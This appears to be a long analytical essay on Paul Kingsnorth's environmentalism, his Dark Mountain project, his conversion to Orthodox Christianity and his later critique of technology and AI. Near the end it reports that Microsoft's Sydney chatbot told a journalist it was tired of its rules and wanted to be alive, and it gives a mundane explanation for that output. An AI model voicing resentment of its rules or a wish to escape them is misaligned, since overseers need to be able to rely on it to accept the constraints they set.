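# Paul Kingsnorth's Conversion to Orthodox Christianity and His Critique of Technology

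## His critique of technology before the conversion

Paul Kingsnorth (born 1972) is an English novelist and essayist who lives in the west of Ireland and writes against what he calls the Machine. He made his name as an environmentalist. At nineteen he joined the protest camp at Twyford Down, a chalk hill near Winchester in the path of a motorway. He later worked for Greenpeace and was deputy editor of the green magazine *The Ecologist* from 1999 to 2001. His second book, *Real England*, attacked what big business was doing to the country's pubs, canals, farms and shops. David Cameron and the archbishop of Canterbury both cited it, according to The Nation's *Paul Kingsnorth's England*. His first novel, *The Wake* (2014), reached the Booker Prize longlist. In January 2021 he joined the Romanian Orthodox Church, one of the national churches of Eastern Christianity.

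Kingsnorth now interprets his earlier career in light of his conversion. On the *Spirit* page of his website, he writes that modernity's spiritual crisis underlies everything he has really written about, and that he has never been a scientific materialist. In 2014, however, he recalled being a teenage atheist of the kind Richard Dawkins would have approved of. What he published at the time is therefore a safer guide to his earlier views.

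### The Machine

Kingsnorth uses "the Machine" to mean technological modernity as a whole, with its devices, its institutions and the way of seeing behind them. In 2009 he wrote "the machine" in lower case and mostly meant the global economy, which had just stalled in the financial crash. By 2012 the term had broadened. His essay *Dark Ecology*, from that year, borrows the image from R. S. Thomas, a Welsh poet and Anglican priest. In the lines he quotes, a machine appears in the distance, singing to itself of money. God commands it to stop, but it looks at him and goes on singing.

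The same essay lists the thinkers behind the idea, among them Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul. Mumford, an American historian, held that the first great machine consisted of the regimented labourers who built the pyramids. Ellul, a French sociologist and lay theologian, called the pursuit of the most efficient method in every area of life "technique", and thought it had slipped out of human control. Kingsnorth, like both men, does not see technology as a collection of gadgets that people can pick up or put down as they like. He takes from the social critic Ivan Illich the point that advanced tools create dependency, because they move power from the person who uses a tool to the organisation that supplies it.

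His homely example is the brushcutter, a motorised strimmer. On a small plot, he says, it is heavier, louder and more dangerous than a scythe, and no faster, yet council workers and even nature reserves use it. He puts this down to a faith that new and complicated things must be better than old and simple ones. (He taught scything, and admits that a tractor will beat a team of mowers across a five-acre meadow.)

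Kingsnorth's larger argument rests on what the writer Ronald Wright calls a progress trap, an improvement that makes things worse in the long run. Stone Age hunters got better at killing, so they ate well and had more children, who needed more game, until the game ran out. On this account, people took up farming because they had to, and their health got worse. Kingsnorth sees the same pattern in the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops and pesticides between the 1940s and the 1970s. It increased the population and degraded the soil, and engineers now offer genetically modified crops as the remedy. He thinks nobody can reform the Machine because each technological fix creates problems that call for another.

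That shows that fixes have drawbacks, but not that the drawbacks always outweigh the benefits, and Kingsnorth gives little attention to the billion people he concedes the Green Revolution may have saved from starving. He was also reading Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose parcel bombs killed three people. Kingsnorth rejected the bombings but admitted that he found few good answers to Kaczynski's claim that only the collapse of technological civilisation can avert disaster.

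### Dark Mountain and the quarrel with the greens

By then he had given up on the environmental movement. In 2009 he and Dougald Hine, another former journalist, founded the Dark Mountain Project, a network of writers and artists who had lost faith in mainstream environmentalism. Its founding pamphlet, *The Dark Mountain Manifesto* (Kingsnorth and Hine, 2009), rejects the belief that the ecological crisis is a set of problems awaiting technological or political solutions. It traces the crisis to the myth of progress, in which each generation lives better than the last, and to the myths that humans are at the centre of the world and separate from nature. Kingsnorth and Hine use "myth" to mean a story that people live by and have forgotten is a story.

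Because they saw stories as the cause, the pair called for "uncivilised" writing that would look at humans from outside, as one species among many. Their model was the Californian poet Robinson Jeffers, who wanted to shift attention "from man to notman". A September 2009 review carried by Common Dreams (2009) noted that they proposed little policy and wanted a change of sensibility instead.

In the manifesto, Kingsnorth and Hine present Christianity as part of the problem. They write that the Enlightenment grafted its vision of an earthly paradise onto Christianity, and they include acting as "God's steward" among humanity's failed attempts to run the world.

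A year later, in *Journey To The Dark Mountain*, a lecture in Scotland, Kingsnorth explained why he had stopped believing in a fix. Scientists were calling for a cut in greenhouse gas emissions of 60 to 80% within two or three decades. The world economy was growing faster than ever on fossil fuels, and he knew of no other fuel that could sustain such cheap growth. To make the cut, governments would have to co-operate on an unprecedented scale, and democracies would have to persuade voters to accept less of everything. He didn't believe any of this would happen. He also doubted that campaigners were asking for the right thing, since "saving the Earth" had come to mean saving its richer inhabitants' way of life.

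Kingsnorth made this complaint most fully in a 2010 essay, later the title essay of *Confessions of a Recovering Environmentalist*, a 2017 collection of 19 essays. Berry (2017) reviewed the collection for the Sierra Club in *Paul Kingsnorth Ditches False Hope for "Dark Ecology"*. In the essay, Kingsnorth recalls becoming green through long walks over the moors with his father, the camp at Twyford Down, and two months in the forests of Borneo. At university he found a word for his outlook, ecocentrism, the view that the living world has value of its own and that humans are not its centre. The road protesters of the 1990s had shared that view, but he thought their successors talked about parts per million of carbon and had no attachment to any actual place.

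Kingsnorth thought carbon accounting had changed what environmentalists were willing to destroy. If carbon was the problem, he argued, anything that generated power without it counted as green, including turbines on wild uplands, solar plants across deserts and barrages in estuaries. Environmentalists who opposed a motorway through downland would welcome a wind power station on the same land. "Destruction minus carbon equals sustainability," he wrote. He also complained that recruits from the left had replaced the movement's love of wild places with a concern for human social justice.

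A friend had already emailed him the obvious objection that climate change would do far more harm to those uplands than turbines. Kingsnorth reports the email fairly but never really answers it. He replies that turbines belong to the same human expansion as motorways, which could be true even if the friend was right about the damage. At the end of the essay he gives up campaigning and goes out walking.

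### The charge of nihilism

Critics called Dark Mountain's founders doomers, misanthropists and nihilists. One critic, writing in Kingsnorth's old magazine, *The Ecologist*, compared the project's followers to the diners in Douglas Adams's novel who enjoy a good steak while watching the universe end. *New Statesman*, reviewing the 2017 collection, regretted that Kingsnorth seemed set on turning allies into enemies.

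In the Scottish lecture, Kingsnorth answered that false hope is worse than none. Readers of the manifesto told him they felt exhilarated because somebody had given them permission to stop pretending. He added that the end of the Western way of living is not the end of life. In a 2014 *New York Times Magazine* profile, which The American Conservative's *Paul Kingsnorth's Alexandria* quotes at length, he said that climate campaigners such as Bill McKibben were promising a result they knew they couldn't deliver. The activist Naomi Klein defended Dark Mountain as a place to grieve, after which, she said, "we can actually change". Kingsnorth agreed about the grief but didn't think it had to lead to anything.

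The charge of nihilism is wrong, because a nihilist values nothing, and Kingsnorth's quarrel with the greens was that they had stopped valuing birch trees and hilltops for their own sake. The accusation of giving up is harder to dismiss. Warming comes in degrees, so a campaign that fails to stop it may still make it less severe. Kingsnorth himself had written in the *Confessions* essay that it was too late for anything except trying to mitigate the worst effects, which fairly describes what many campaigners do.

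The philosopher John Gray liked the manifesto's attack on progress but worried that its expectation of a cleansing catastrophe was itself apocalyptic thinking. By 2010 Kingsnorth was forecasting a long, stuttering decline rather than apocalypse or progress.

### What was already religious

Before Kingsnorth's conversion, Rod Dreher, a Christian columnist who admired him, wrote that Kingsnorth was not formally religious but had a religious sensibility. Dreher cited an essay about a cave as evidence (The American Conservative's *St. Benedict & The Dark Mountain* is largely about how similar the two men's pessimism was).

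*In The Black Chamber* (2014) describes how Kingsnorth took his family deep into a mountain at Niaux, in the French Pyrenees, to see bison that hunters painted there some 15,000 years ago. He felt an unexpected awe and decided that the painters had come to meet the sacred. He had felt the same awe on hilltops and in rainforests, but never in church. He saw the sacred as immanent, meaning present in the wild world itself. He rejected transcendence, which places the sacred beyond the material world, and with it a lawgiving God, a messiah and an afterlife. He was willing to serve a god if the word meant "nature, life, the world".

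He then turned to de-extinction, the plan of Stewart Brand and other technologists to bring back the mammoth by genetic engineering. The practical objections were that the animal would really be a modified elephant, that there was no steppe to put it on, and that living elephants needed the money more. None of these explained the horror he felt. With some embarrassment, he used the words "sin" and "blasphemy". Modern people, he wrote, have "killed God and raised Progress in His place". He was therefore already objecting to engineers usurping a creator's role years before he believed in a creator.

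Kingsnorth defends his horror by citing the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that people mostly reason to justify what intuition has already decided. This helps him less than he supposes, because if Haidt is right, the argument applies equally to Kingsnorth's revulsion and Brand's enthusiasm, and gives no reason to trust one over the other.

Kingsnorth next came to treat technology itself as something like a rival god. In *The keyboard and the spade*, Kingsnorth (2015) challenged Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, who believes that the world's technologies now form a single living force, the "technium". Kingsnorth partly agreed. He thought the web of machines was becoming autonomous and was somehow using people to create itself, though he called this a hunch and not a theory. He was struck that in Kelly's story, a power beyond human understanding promises paradise to those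 who surrender to it. He read it as a tale about God's death and His replacement by machines.

Three years later, in *A Storm Blown From Paradise* (2018), Kingsnorth offered a theory of where that tale came from. He began with the poet W. B. Yeats, who thought that history turns in cycles of about two thousand years. Most cultures, Kingsnorth argued, have pictured time as a circle because nature moves in circles. Judaism, Christianity and Islam pictured it as a line from Genesis to Apocalypse, with a Sky Father above the world and a better place to go after death. Secular moderns kept this linear view of time without the Father. On this view, Progress, with a capital, is a religion that seeks transcendence through machines, and the dream of uploading the mind to a computer is a new version of heaven. He thought ecological ruin came from always wanting to be somewhere else. He hoped that an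 age of monotheisms might be ending and that smaller visions would follow, focused "less on the sky and more on the ground".

This is shaky as history, and some of the best evidence against it is in Kingsnorth's own earlier work. *Dark Ecology* describes prehistoric hunters, who knew nothing of Genesis, wiping out wildlife on continent after continent, with a thousand mammoths at a single slaughter site. A linear idea of time may make such destruction worse, but people were plainly capable of it without one.

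### *Alexandria*

Kingsnorth turned the same critique into fiction in his novel *Alexandria* (2020). It is set about a thousand years from now in the east of England, which has flooded after the seas rose 60 metres, and follows a tiny community that worships a goddess called Lady. According to Publishers Weekly, her opponent is Wayland, who comes across as an all-powerful artificial intelligence left over from the lost civilisation, though his true nature emerges only later. His emissary, K, hunts down the last humans and tries to persuade them to give up their bodies and upload to Alexandria, a kind of heaven. Church Life Journal's *Paul Kingsnorth's Green Götterdämmerung* describes how K tempts each of them with a different shape: a cat for the little girl, a forbidden lover for the young man, and youth for the old.

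K's purpose is to restore the Earth by removing people from it. K is an odd villain for Kingsnorth, who had been calling humanity a destructive empire for ten years. Aris Roussinos, in the Washington Examiner's *The black-pilled laureate of modern Britain*, thought K's speeches sounded like Kingsnorth's own essays. The community's faith is a patchwork, and Front Porch Republic's *I can not live in this world* (2021) identifies bird augury, totem poles and traces of a Catholic cloister in it.

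In October 2020 Kingsnorth told The American Conservative that his novel's central question was how far humans should live within nature's limits and how far they should remake the world in their own image. He said he had realised only fairly recently that this was a religious question, because religions teach people to accept limits, and that he had written the novel partly to work out whether a worthy life needs faith. These remarks need some care as evidence of his earlier views, because he was already turning to Christianity by then. The novel itself is older, since Robins mentions in *Paul Kingsnorth's Transhuman Apocalypse Unfolds in an Old English Fenland* that Kingsnorth swore off writing after finishing it, a decision he described in a 2019 book.

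### The position in 2019

In the period just before his conversion, when he practised Zen and then neo-paganism, Kingsnorth held that industrial civilisation was killing the living world and taming its own people, and that its technology was beginning to escape its makers' control. The loss of wild, non-human life mattered most to him.

He was less settled about the cause. He had blamed the stories of progress and human centrality, then the ratchet of progress traps, then the linear view of time that moderns inherited from monotheism. These explanations don't fit together well. If hunger pushed people into farming whatever they believed, it is hard to see how better stories could have kept them out of the trap, or could get anyone out of it now.

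Kingsnorth thought that nobody could save the world and that people should distrust anyone who offered to. In 2012 he had given himself five tentative answers to the question of what to do: withdrawing from the fray, protecting non-human life where possible, doing physical work in a particular place, insisting that nature has a value beyond its usefulness, and building refuges for whatever is worth keeping. None of them requires a church or a creed, although he illustrated the last with a monastery librarian in the Dark Ages, guarding the old books while empires rose and fell outside.

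## The conversion as he tells it

Kingsnorth gave his fullest account of becoming a Christian in *The Cross and the Machine*, an essay for First Things, an American magazine of religion and public life. It came out in the June/July 2021 issue, about five months after his baptism, and was online by the middle of May. Part of it is a memoir of how he came to believe, and the rest is an argument that a society without God will wreck the Earth.

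### From the visitors' book to the coven

Kingsnorth begins his account with a prank he played at fifteen or sixteen, when he went into an old church with some school friends and wrote threats in the visitors' book, signed "SATAN". His family never went to church. He learned the hymns and the Lord's Prayer at school, and grew into an atheist who enjoyed proving Christians wrong. But he kept visiting empty churches without telling anyone, and on long walks in the hills with his father he felt some old power moving through the land. He now says that feeling was his religion at the time, and that his atheism "amounted mainly to arguing with Christians".

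After years of activism he wanted a spiritual discipline with rules and a tradition behind it. He had no time for the market-stall kind of spirituality, with its dreamcatchers and weekend drum workshops, because he thought it gave people only what they already wanted. It didn't occur to him to ask a vicar. For his fortieth birthday, in 2012, he went to Wales for a week-long retreat in Zen, a school of Buddhism built around silent seated meditation. He practised for five or six years and still considers Zen a serious path. But he came to feel that it had compassion without love, and he found that he wanted to worship. (His dates are a little loose. Kingsnorth, in *The Witness*, a 2015 essay for the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, put his first retreat in the previous year and its length at five days.)

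Kingsnorth found God in nature, so he looked for a nature religion and joined a Wiccan coven. Wicca is a modern religion of witchcraft. The Englishman Gerald Gardner founded it in the 1950s and claimed to have discovered the remains of a pre-Christian goddess cult. Kingsnorth says Gardner made this up, but he liked the religion Gardner had put together, with its goddess and horned god, its spells, and a law book that initiates copy by hand. His coven met in the woods under the full moon, and he became a priest, as every initiate does. He came away convinced that magic works, though he adds that "who it works for is another question".

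### The dream, the illness and the concert

From here he describes being pursued. His wife told him over dinner that he was going to become a Christian, though she couldn't say why. A few months later he dreamed of Jesus and understood that Jesus was to be the next step on his path. Then Christians seemed to turn up everywhere. Strangers emailed him, priests asked for help with their writing, and a man on Facebook said God had told him in a dream to convert Kingsnorth. One evening, just before an important ritual, he felt too sick and dizzy to enter the coven's temple, and he believed someone had stopped him.

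Kingsnorth's conversion to Christianity ended at his son's music school concert. As he walked to his chair in a hotel function room full of parents, he suddenly seemed to see how everyone there was connected, and he felt such love for them that he had to go and sit in the corridor. "I had just become a Christian," he writes, though he can't remember when this was.

Kingsnorth remembers reading *Nostos*, the autobiography of the Irish philosopher John Moriarty, in the early spring of 2020. Moriarty had given up the Christianity of his rural childhood, become an academic in Canada, lost faith in academic reason, and gone home to the mountains of Connacht. There he had a vision of a starless void and decided that only the Christian story was big enough to hold what he had seen. He wrote that he had been looking for "a truth I would surrender to", and Kingsnorth realised that he wanted the same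 thing. Moriarty also called the story of Christianity the story of humanity's rebellion against God. Kingsnorth had never thought of it that way, and he built the argument of his own essay on the idea. Moriarty's mixing of the Gospels with Buddhist scripture, the *Mahabharata* and Irish folk tales probably helped, since Kingsnorth had been searching in similar places.

Rod Dreher, who is Orthodox himself, recalls something the essay leaves out. In *From Dark Chamber To Baptismal River* (The American Conservative, February 2021), he writes that the two men had begun emailing about a year earlier. Kingsnorth told him he had been exploring Christianity a good deal, and Dreher recommended a book on Orthodox spirituality. Kingsnorth writes that he found his answers "in the one place I never thought to look", but Dreher had suggested he look there. Kingsnorth was a more active seeker than his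 story of being pursued suggests, though the story may still be true to how it felt, since a man can read about a faith and dread it at the same time.

On 6 January 2021 Kingsnorth was baptised into the Romanian Orthodox Church in the freezing River Shannon. The day was Theophany, the feast on which Orthodox Christians celebrate Christ's baptism in the Jordan. In an interview for Plough's *The Technology of Demons* (2023), he explained that he had started exploring the faith at a small monastery near his home, the first Orthodox monastery in Ireland.

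### What the vicars lacked

Kingsnorth recalls two sorts of vicar from the Church of England of his youth. Stuffy vicars gave moral lessons full of vineyards and fishing boats to children who were thinking about their home computers. Trendy vicars wore jeans and put Michael Jackson songs into their sermons. He thought the trendy sort much worse, because anyone who wanted pop culture could have it without Jesus. He found no mystery in either, and no sign of the promised connection with God.

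In Orthodoxy he found living saints, a central ritual whose power he can't explain, and what he calls a mystical path instead of "a dusty moral template". He also liked its resistance to change. In a 2022 interview with Tessa Carman, published as *Following Christ in the Machine Age* (2025), he said the Orthodox had barely changed their liturgy or moral teaching in a thousand years, so the Machine was less present there than in any other church he had been to. He said Orthodox priests would all tell him more or less the same thing about the resurrection, while an English Anglican would probably call it a metaphor.

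The theology mattered too. In his 2014 essay about the cave at Niaux, Kingsnorth had accepted a sacred presence within nature and rejected anything beyond it. Orthodox theologians distinguish between God's essence, which no creature can know, and God's energies, through which God is present in creation. This distinction allowed him to believe in a God beyond the world and still keep his belief in the presence he had felt on the hills. He told Carman that the idea was only "a bit less prevalent" among Western Christians, so he might have found it in a Western church. His account isn't a very fair comparison of churches, because he judges the Church of England by his impressions as a bored schoolboy and Orthodoxy by a monastery chapel before dawn, with snow on the ground, at a time when he badly wanted a church.

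### From limits to the Cross

The essay starts from the early green thinkers Leopold Kohr and E. F. Schumacher, who taught that ecological breakdown comes from a failure to respect limits. Modern economies depend on people consuming more and more, and modern culture encourages them to satisfy every appetite. People learn limits from their culture, so for Kingsnorth a crisis of limits is a crisis of culture. He also claims that every living culture has a spiritual core, a central belief about how people, nature and the divine are related, so a crisis of culture is a crisis of spirit. People who lose this core still worship something, he argues, and he quotes G. K. Chesterton's remark that they will worship the world, and above all the strongest thing in it. So modern people, in his account, have rebelled against God and set about "building a machine to replace God". Since self-will caused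 the trouble, the cure is to give up one's own will and follow God's. He concludes that the choice is "the Cross or the machine".

The part about limits is the strongest, since nobody can empty the seas indefinitely. But people can sometimes respect a limit without a change of spirit. In 1987 governments signed a treaty to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they have largely done it, with the help of some substitute chemicals. Carbon is much harder to give up, but the reasons Kingsnorth gave for this in 2010 were economic growth, cheap fuel and unwilling voters. He could reply that the love of growth is itself the spiritual sickness. But if every political failure counts as a spiritual one, it's hard to see what evidence could count against him.

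His boldest claim is that ours is the only culture in history to have denied the need to live within limits. Peter Franklin replied in UnHerd's *Is Christianity the anti-green religion?* (May 2021) that people were remaking whole landscapes before the Bronze Age, and that they hunted mammoths, giant sloths and elephant birds to extinction. Kingsnorth had himself described such extinctions in *Dark Ecology* and again in *The Witness*. In 2023 he told Plough that changing the climate was "only a larger scale version" of what people had been doing thousands of years ago. If that's right, modern culture is not the exception he claimed it was.

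Kingsnorth was writing about what cultures believe, which isn't always how they behave. He could improve the claim by saying that other peoples broke limits but only modern people deny that limits should exist. Many earlier societies also lived fairly gently. A reader commenting on Franklin's UnHerd article quoted research led by the geographer Erle Ellis, which found that people have shaped most of the Earth's land for at least 12,000 years and mostly kept its biodiversity intact.

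Even so, this version no longer supports Kingsnorth's conclusion. He believes that the painters at Niaux saw something sacred in the animals around them. If Stone Age hunters also helped to wipe out the mammoth, a sense of the sacred doesn't keep people within limits. Ancient Egypt is just as much of a problem for him, because its sacred centre was about as elaborate as any culture's, yet his later book counts it as a Machine society, according to Crisis Magazine's *Against the Machine?*.

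Franklin concedes that the first countries to industrialise were Christian in culture. Kingsnorth answers that they didn't live by Christ's teachings, and that people who "truly lived them" could never build an empire. His answer depends heavily on the word "truly". Byzantium was an Orthodox empire for roughly a thousand years, and Kingsnorth would have to say that the Byzantines weren't really living their faith. Perhaps they weren't, but nobody can point to a society that has tried his remedy, and he allows at the end of the essay that people may always fail to follow it.

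Even if every culture needs a sacred centre, that wouldn't make Christianity true, because a society can hold together around a false belief. Kingsnorth wrote on his Substack the same week that a culture's sacred order could be Islamic, Hindu or Daoist, or could rest on the worship of Odin. Dreher quotes the passage approvingly in The American Conservative's *Paul Kingsnorth Comes Home*.

Kingsnorth doesn't recommend Christianity for its social usefulness. He is scathing about the "Defenders of the West" who want to preserve Christendom but have little interest in Christ, and he quotes the historian Christopher Lasch's warning that God, not culture, deserves unconditional reverence. His argument about culture is best read as explaining why he went looking for a religion. He relies on what happened to him to explain why he settled on Christianity.

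### The command to subdue the Earth

Kingsnorth once objected to Christianity partly because of a verse in the first chapter of Genesis, in which God tells humans to fill the Earth and subdue it. As an environmentalist, he saw this instruction as part of the problem, and it was one reason he turned to Buddhism. He has since reversed his view of Genesis. In the Plough interview, he said that the second chapter "just obsesses me". In it, God makes a human being out of soil and breath and puts him in a garden to tend and keep it. People then choose knowledge and power over communion with God. Soon Cain founds a city, one of his descendants works metal, and people build the Tower of Babel. Kingsnorth had wanted to know since he was young what was wrong with the world, and he found an answer in this story.

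He has mostly moved to a different chapter, though, rather than explained the verse that bothered him. Franklin does try to explain it in UnHerd, arguing that God had just pronounced the world good, so He can hardly have been telling people to destroy it, and that He gave them only plants to eat. A later critic, in First Things' *For Christian Civilization*, complains that Kingsnorth starts the Bible at Genesis 2 and so misses the force of the command to rule. The critic argues that humans were made to be stewards, and that stewards build things and use technology.

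Kingsnorth admitted to Carman that care for creation is "definitely not a central part of the tradition", although some saints and teachers have stressed it. His green reading of Genesis is reasonable, but his earlier suspicion of Christianity also had some basis.

### Experience as evidence

"I became a Christian because I knew, suddenly, that it was true," Kingsnorth writes. He didn't argue himself into his faith, and he says there is no point in arguing with him about it. But he denies that it is irrational, because the more he learned about Christianity, the better it fitted his experience of the world and of people.

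The biologist Jerry Coyne, a prominent atheist, sees this as a decisive reason to reject Kingsnorth's belief. Kingsnorth had said in an article that his conversion wasn't a "rational choice", and that religion persists because people keep having experiences of God. Coyne replied in Why Evolution Is True's *The Free Press touts God again* (2025) that such experiences may well be delusions or hallucinations and are not evidence. Four days later, in *The Free Press touts faith again* (2025), he responded to an extract from Kingsnorth's new book by asking how Kingsnorth knows that there is a god and that Christianity is the right religion.

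Coyne also points out that experiences of God come from chemicals and neurons in the brain. That proves little, because accurate perceptions do too. His question about the right religion is much harder to answer. At the concert, Kingsnorth felt a connection between everyone in the room and a great love for them, neither of which is specifically Christian. As a Buddhist, he had written in *The Witness* that felt experiences of deep connection with all life are central to virtually all spiritual traditions. He says that at the concert he knew who was responsible, but by then he already knew whom to expect from a dream and months of coincidences.

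He had had other powerful experiences before his conversion. He felt awe in the cave at Niaux, something in him "flipped open" at the Zen retreat, and he saw magic work in the coven. He doesn't take any of these as proof of the religion that went with it. He says his conversion is different because the emptiness they left inside him has now gone. That is a good reason for him to stay in his church, but not much of a reason for anyone else to join.

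Paul Monk, an Australian writer, criticizes Kingsnorth's attitude to reason in Rationale's *Paul Kingsnorth's new religiousness*. He is replying to a later essay, in which Kingsnorth wrote that the biggest lie his culture told him was that humans could reason their way to freedom. Monk objects that Kingsnorth spends the essay reasoning with his readers, and so takes part in what he calls a lie. This objection is too quick, because by freedom Kingsnorth means release from one's own appetites, and a person can consistently argue that arguments won't deliver that. Monk makes a stronger objection when he says that if a religious revival really were under way, people would have to use reason to choose which version of the faith to join. Kingsnorth offers only his own story as a guide in *The Cross and the Machine*.

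### Reading the past backwards

In the essay, Kingsnorth describes his years as an activist as though they had been about God all along. He calls the destruction of nature a rebellion against God, and activism "a staging post on the road to realization". Some of this predates his conversion, as he was already writing in 2014 that modern people had put Progress in God's place. But as a young man at Twyford Down he thought he was defending a hill, and when he gave up campaigning he blamed economic growth and the myth of progress. He took the idea of a rebellion against God from Moriarty in 2020.

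He had already told the story of those years differently in *The Witness*, where he described campaigning as an attempt at control. Greens wanted nature to stay as they had always known it, he wrote, but everything on Earth passes away, and he asked whether trying to hold on to it was what Buddhists call clinging. He wrote that he had despaired as a campaigner and that a few things had saved him, including a sense of geological time. Buddhism had taught him to pay attention and to stop projecting his wishes onto the world.

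Eight years later he told Plough that becoming a Christian had lifted the despair of his activist days, and that this was the biggest change in his life. Both accounts may be honest, since despair can come back. But there is reason to be cautious about the Christian account, because he has now explained his campaigning years through two religions, each time presenting the one he held as the remedy.

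His account of his own unbelief has a similar problem. In February 2021, The American Conservative quoted his claim that he was never a scientific materialist. This is compatible with the teenage atheism he recalls in the essay, since a boy who feels a power in the hills could easily deny God without believing that only matter exists. Kingsnorth also told Plough that he was obsessed with ghosts as a child. But he also said that the materialist mindset had soaked into him in spite of himself, and in the essay he recalls that even as he was leaving Zen for paganism, he ruled out the resurrection because it was impossible, as a materialist would.

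A reviewer who had followed Kingsnorth since Dark Mountain recalls, in Mere Orthodoxy's *Imagining Life Outside the Machine*, greeting news of the conversion with "joy but not surprise". Kingsnorth had been looking for something to revere long before 2020. But he was not looking for a God who gives laws, at least in 2014, and obedience to such a God is the newest element in *The Cross and the Machine*.

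## The essays of 2021 to 2023: from ecological limits to the Antichrist

In 2021, the year of his baptism, Kingsnorth began *The Abbey of Misrule*, a series of essays on the newsletter platform Substack. He had spent the previous decade arguing that industrial society ignores the limits of nature. By spring 2023 he was arguing that a hostile intelligence might be at work behind that society's screens, and that AI might be giving this intelligence a body.

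### The pandemic

His new faith is the obvious explanation for this change, but the pandemic is an alternative. Covid-19 reached Europe in early 2020, around the time he was reading Moriarty, and Ireland was in lockdown when he was baptised in the Shannon the following January. He saw the official response as technocratic control, and in 2022 he published the ebook *The Vaccine Moment: Covid, Control and the Machine*. That February he told Carman that there would have been no vaccine passports or mandates without the smartphone, which he called a monitoring device. He expected other control systems to follow.

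This claim was too strong. The European Union's certificate also came on paper, and Ireland had stopped requiring it in pubs and restaurants less than three weeks before he spoke to Carman. The Irish government gave up the passes surprisingly fast, which is evidence against the idea that they were a step towards total control.

The pandemic explains some of what was new in his writing. His earlier essays were mostly about growth, carbon and wild places, and he now added QR codes, digital currencies and censorship. But the pandemic alone doesn't explain why he wrote about the Antichrist, since many people opposed vaccine passports purely on civil liberties grounds. He had also imagined something coming through the internet before he became a Christian, in "The Basilisk", a 2020 short story in which the internet is a portal. He told Plough three years later that it was speculative fiction at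 the time, "but now I'm not sure that it is". Most likely the pandemic convinced him that the Machine was closing in, and Christianity gave him a name for what he thought was driving it.

### *What Progress Wants*

In his 2022 essay *What Progress Wants*, Kingsnorth describes drinking beer by a fire with a new friend and discussing the previous two years: the covid rules, the surveillance, the collapse of trust, and the war in Europe. Both men felt that something larger was moving beneath these events, and the friend said he sometimes felt he was living in 1913.

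Kingsnorth then cites other writers in support. René Guénon, a French mystic who became a Sufi Muslim, thought the West had abandoned eternal truth for a "reign of quantity", a world of pure materialism. He called the age satanic because it presented lies as truth and disorder as order. Ivan Illich, whom Kingsnorth had cited in 2012 as a critic of tools, was also an unorthodox Catholic who believed he was living in the time of the Antichrist. Illich thought Christ had shown that love must be given freely, but that the Church and then the liberal state had tried to guarantee it by law, producing something that resembles Christian love but isn't free. The Beat poet Allen Ginsberg, in *Howl*, identified industrial America with Moloch, a pagan god who demanded human sacrifice.

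Kingsnorth also cites Kevin Kelly, who favours technology. In 2015 Kingsnorth had partly agreed with Kelly's idea that technology forms a single self-directing system, the technium. In these later essays he adds that saints would recognise the story, and that "AI" can sound like another way of saying "Anti-Christ".

Most of the argument comes from Augusto Del Noce, an Italian Catholic philosopher who defined a modern person as someone who thinks that certain things are "no longer possible", above all the supernatural. People who stop believing in another world try to perfect this one, so revolution replaces religion. Each revolution destroys more tradition and authority, until nothing restrains power. He predicted a new totalitarianism without jackboots, in which managers rule in the name of science and global corporations are the only large institutions left.

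Kingsnorth asks his readers to humour him and imagine a force behind all this, which he calls Progress. He then asks what it wants and gives nine answers: the end of history, the end of transcendence, the death of God, permanent revolution, colonisation, the uprooting of everything, liberation from everything, to move beyond nature and, finally, "to replace us". Kingsnorth (2022) cut the covid opening and four of the nine answers for a shorter version in UnHerd that May. The argument is hardly weaker without them, so the pandemic seems to have prompted the essay but added little support for its argument.

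The thinkers Kingsnorth cites agree that something has gone badly wrong, but not on what it is. Illich called the modern age "the most obviously Christian epoch", while Del Noce thought its defining act was to exclude the supernatural. If Illich is right, returning to the Church is a doubtful remedy, because the Church started the trouble. Kingsnorth says they are all grasping at one unseen thing, but they may be grasping at several. Del Noce's forecast that national governments would decline also fits badly with the pandemic, when those governments closed borders and told people to stay at home.

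Kingsnorth writes of what Progress "wants" but leaves open whether it is a conscious being. He suggests that people may have created the force, that it may always have been there, that it may have become self-aware, or that modern systems may have become too complex to steer. The last possibility requires no spirit and is close to what Ellul had said about technique decades earlier. All nine answers to what Progress wants could describe where a runaway economy is heading.

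By the end, though, Kingsnorth settles on a definition: "What Anti-Christ wants is the opposite of transcendence." He reasons that Christ brought something from beyond the world into it, so His opponent will bring a world of pure matter in which people can reshape anything, "from rainforests to the human body". This connects his earlier ecology to his new theology, since clearing a forest and redesigning a person become the same offence.

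The definition describes a spirit of pure matter, which is hard to reconcile with Kelly, who expects technology to free itself from matter, and with the transhumanists, some of whom want to leave their bodies behind. The letters of John, the only books of the Bible that use the word "antichrist", apply it to people who deny that Christ came in the flesh. By that test, someone who longs to be uploaded is suspect for despising matter. Kingsnorth could reply, with Del Noce, that a heaven people build for themselves is still inside the world. That is a fair answer, but it makes self-sufficiency the real offence and materialism only one form of it.

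In *A Storm Blown From Paradise* (2018), Kingsnorth blamed monotheists for teaching people to look beyond the Earth, but in 2022 he blamed modern people for refusing to do so. He still described Progress as a substitute religion, but he reversed his account of its cause and cure without explaining why his earlier diagnosis was wrong.

### Four questions about the internet

On 13 April 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Kingsnorth published "The Universal", the first half of a long essay on the internet. *AI Demonic* (Kingsnorth, 2023), a version of this essay, appeared in Touchstone, a Christian magazine. In July, The Free Press, an American news site, published a shorter version (Kingsnorth, 2023) as a counterpoint to the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that AI will save the world. His first sentence, which calls the internet and its consequences "a disaster for the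 human race", adapts the opening of Kaczynski's manifesto.

He divides the essay into four questions. The first is why digital technology feels so revolutionary, and he answers that something is being born. His main example is Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that told the journalist Kevin Roose it was tired of its rules and wanted "to be alive". Kingsnorth sees this as an inhuman intelligence struggling to emerge. Mere Orthodoxy's *AI and the Forces of Darkness* summarises the journalist Ezra Klein's more mundane explanation, that Roose wanted the chatbot to get weird and it had learned from human writing how a weird AI talks.

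Next he asks what impulse is behind the technology. He turns to Marshall McLuhan, a Canadian media theorist, who held that every tool extends some human capacity. A club extends the fist and a wheel extends the legs. In 1964 McLuhan wrote that electric technology had extended the central nervous system, and that the final stage would be a technological simulation of consciousness.

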